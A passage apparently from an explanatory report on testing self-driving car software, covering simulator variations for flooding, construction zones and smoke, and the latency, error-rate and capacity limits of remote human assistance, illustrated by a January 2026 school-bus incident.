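2. Vary the depth of the water, the light, the speed of the road and whether other cars are driving through.
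3. Add harmless twins, such as a wet road that shines like deep water.
4. Hide some of the variations from the engineers who repair the software.
5. Count how often the fleet meets standing water, so that the results can feed into the estimated crash rate.

The first step is needed even though everyone already knows that the old software failed, because the simulator may make the water easier to detect than it was on the night. If so, the new software will pass for the wrong reason.

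Tests based on the recall over freeway construction zones need different variations. The car has to recognise that a lane is closed even if somebody has knocked over the cones or parked a truck in front of the sign. The tests should also include a harmless counterpart, a construction zone beside an open lane, where the car should keep going because stopping on a freeway would itself be dangerous.

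Smoke is especially hard to test because it can hide a firefighter from the cameras and scatter the laser light. A simulator that gets these effects wrong will give meaningless results, so engineers need recordings of real smoke before they can trust simulated smoke. The pedestrian image sets that Hsu reviewed had none. Steam from a manhole would be a good harmless case to test alongside smoke.

Restricting the operating domain while engineers work on a repair requires new tests. If a company forbids driving in heavy rain, a storm can still begin halfway through a trip. The company therefore has to test whether the car can recognize that it is leaving its domain and stop in time somewhere that isn't about to flood, instead of whether it can drive through the storm.

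### What remote assistance can cover

When a car's software can't interpret a situation, it can also send a request for help to a person. In 2020, Waymo explained that its remote assistants can confirm what the car has detected, add information and tell it to pull over, but can't steer or brake. Waymo also said that the car doesn't need their help for anything "safety-critical or latency-sensitive" (where a delay would matter).

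If asking a remote assistant a question and getting an answer takes five seconds, a car at 30 miles per hour travels 67 metres in that time. This is too slow to help with the red-light runner, the pedestrian behind the van or the swerving cyclist. Remote assistance is useful for a blocked street or a confusing construction zone, where the car can stop safely and wait.

Remote assistance also depends on the car detecting that it needs help. Software that mistakes a flooded lane for a wet one will not request help. Remote assistance can therefore cover some of the situations that the tests missed, but not those that the software misjudges with high confidence, which are more dangerous.

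People also make mistakes, as the assistant did in the school-bus incident of 12 January 2026. Suppose a fleet meets 5,000 school buses a week and refers 2 per cent of them to assistants. If the assistants are right 99 per cent of the time, there will still be about one violation a week. The incident also counts against Waymo's 2020 claim, because the assistant's answer affected whether the car drove past a bus that children might have been getting off.

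A flood or a power cut could leave hundreds of cars needing help at once. If 20 assistants each take 30 seconds per request, they can handle 40 requests a minute, and the last of 400 cars will wait ten minutes. Some of those cars may be standing in rising water or blocking a fire engine.

Engineers should therefore test the car and the assistants together. They can run each relevant scenario with the assistant answering correctly, late, wrongly or not at all. If a wrong answer is enough to send the car past a stopped school bus, the software should keep checking the bus's lights and stop arm, whatever the assistant tells it.
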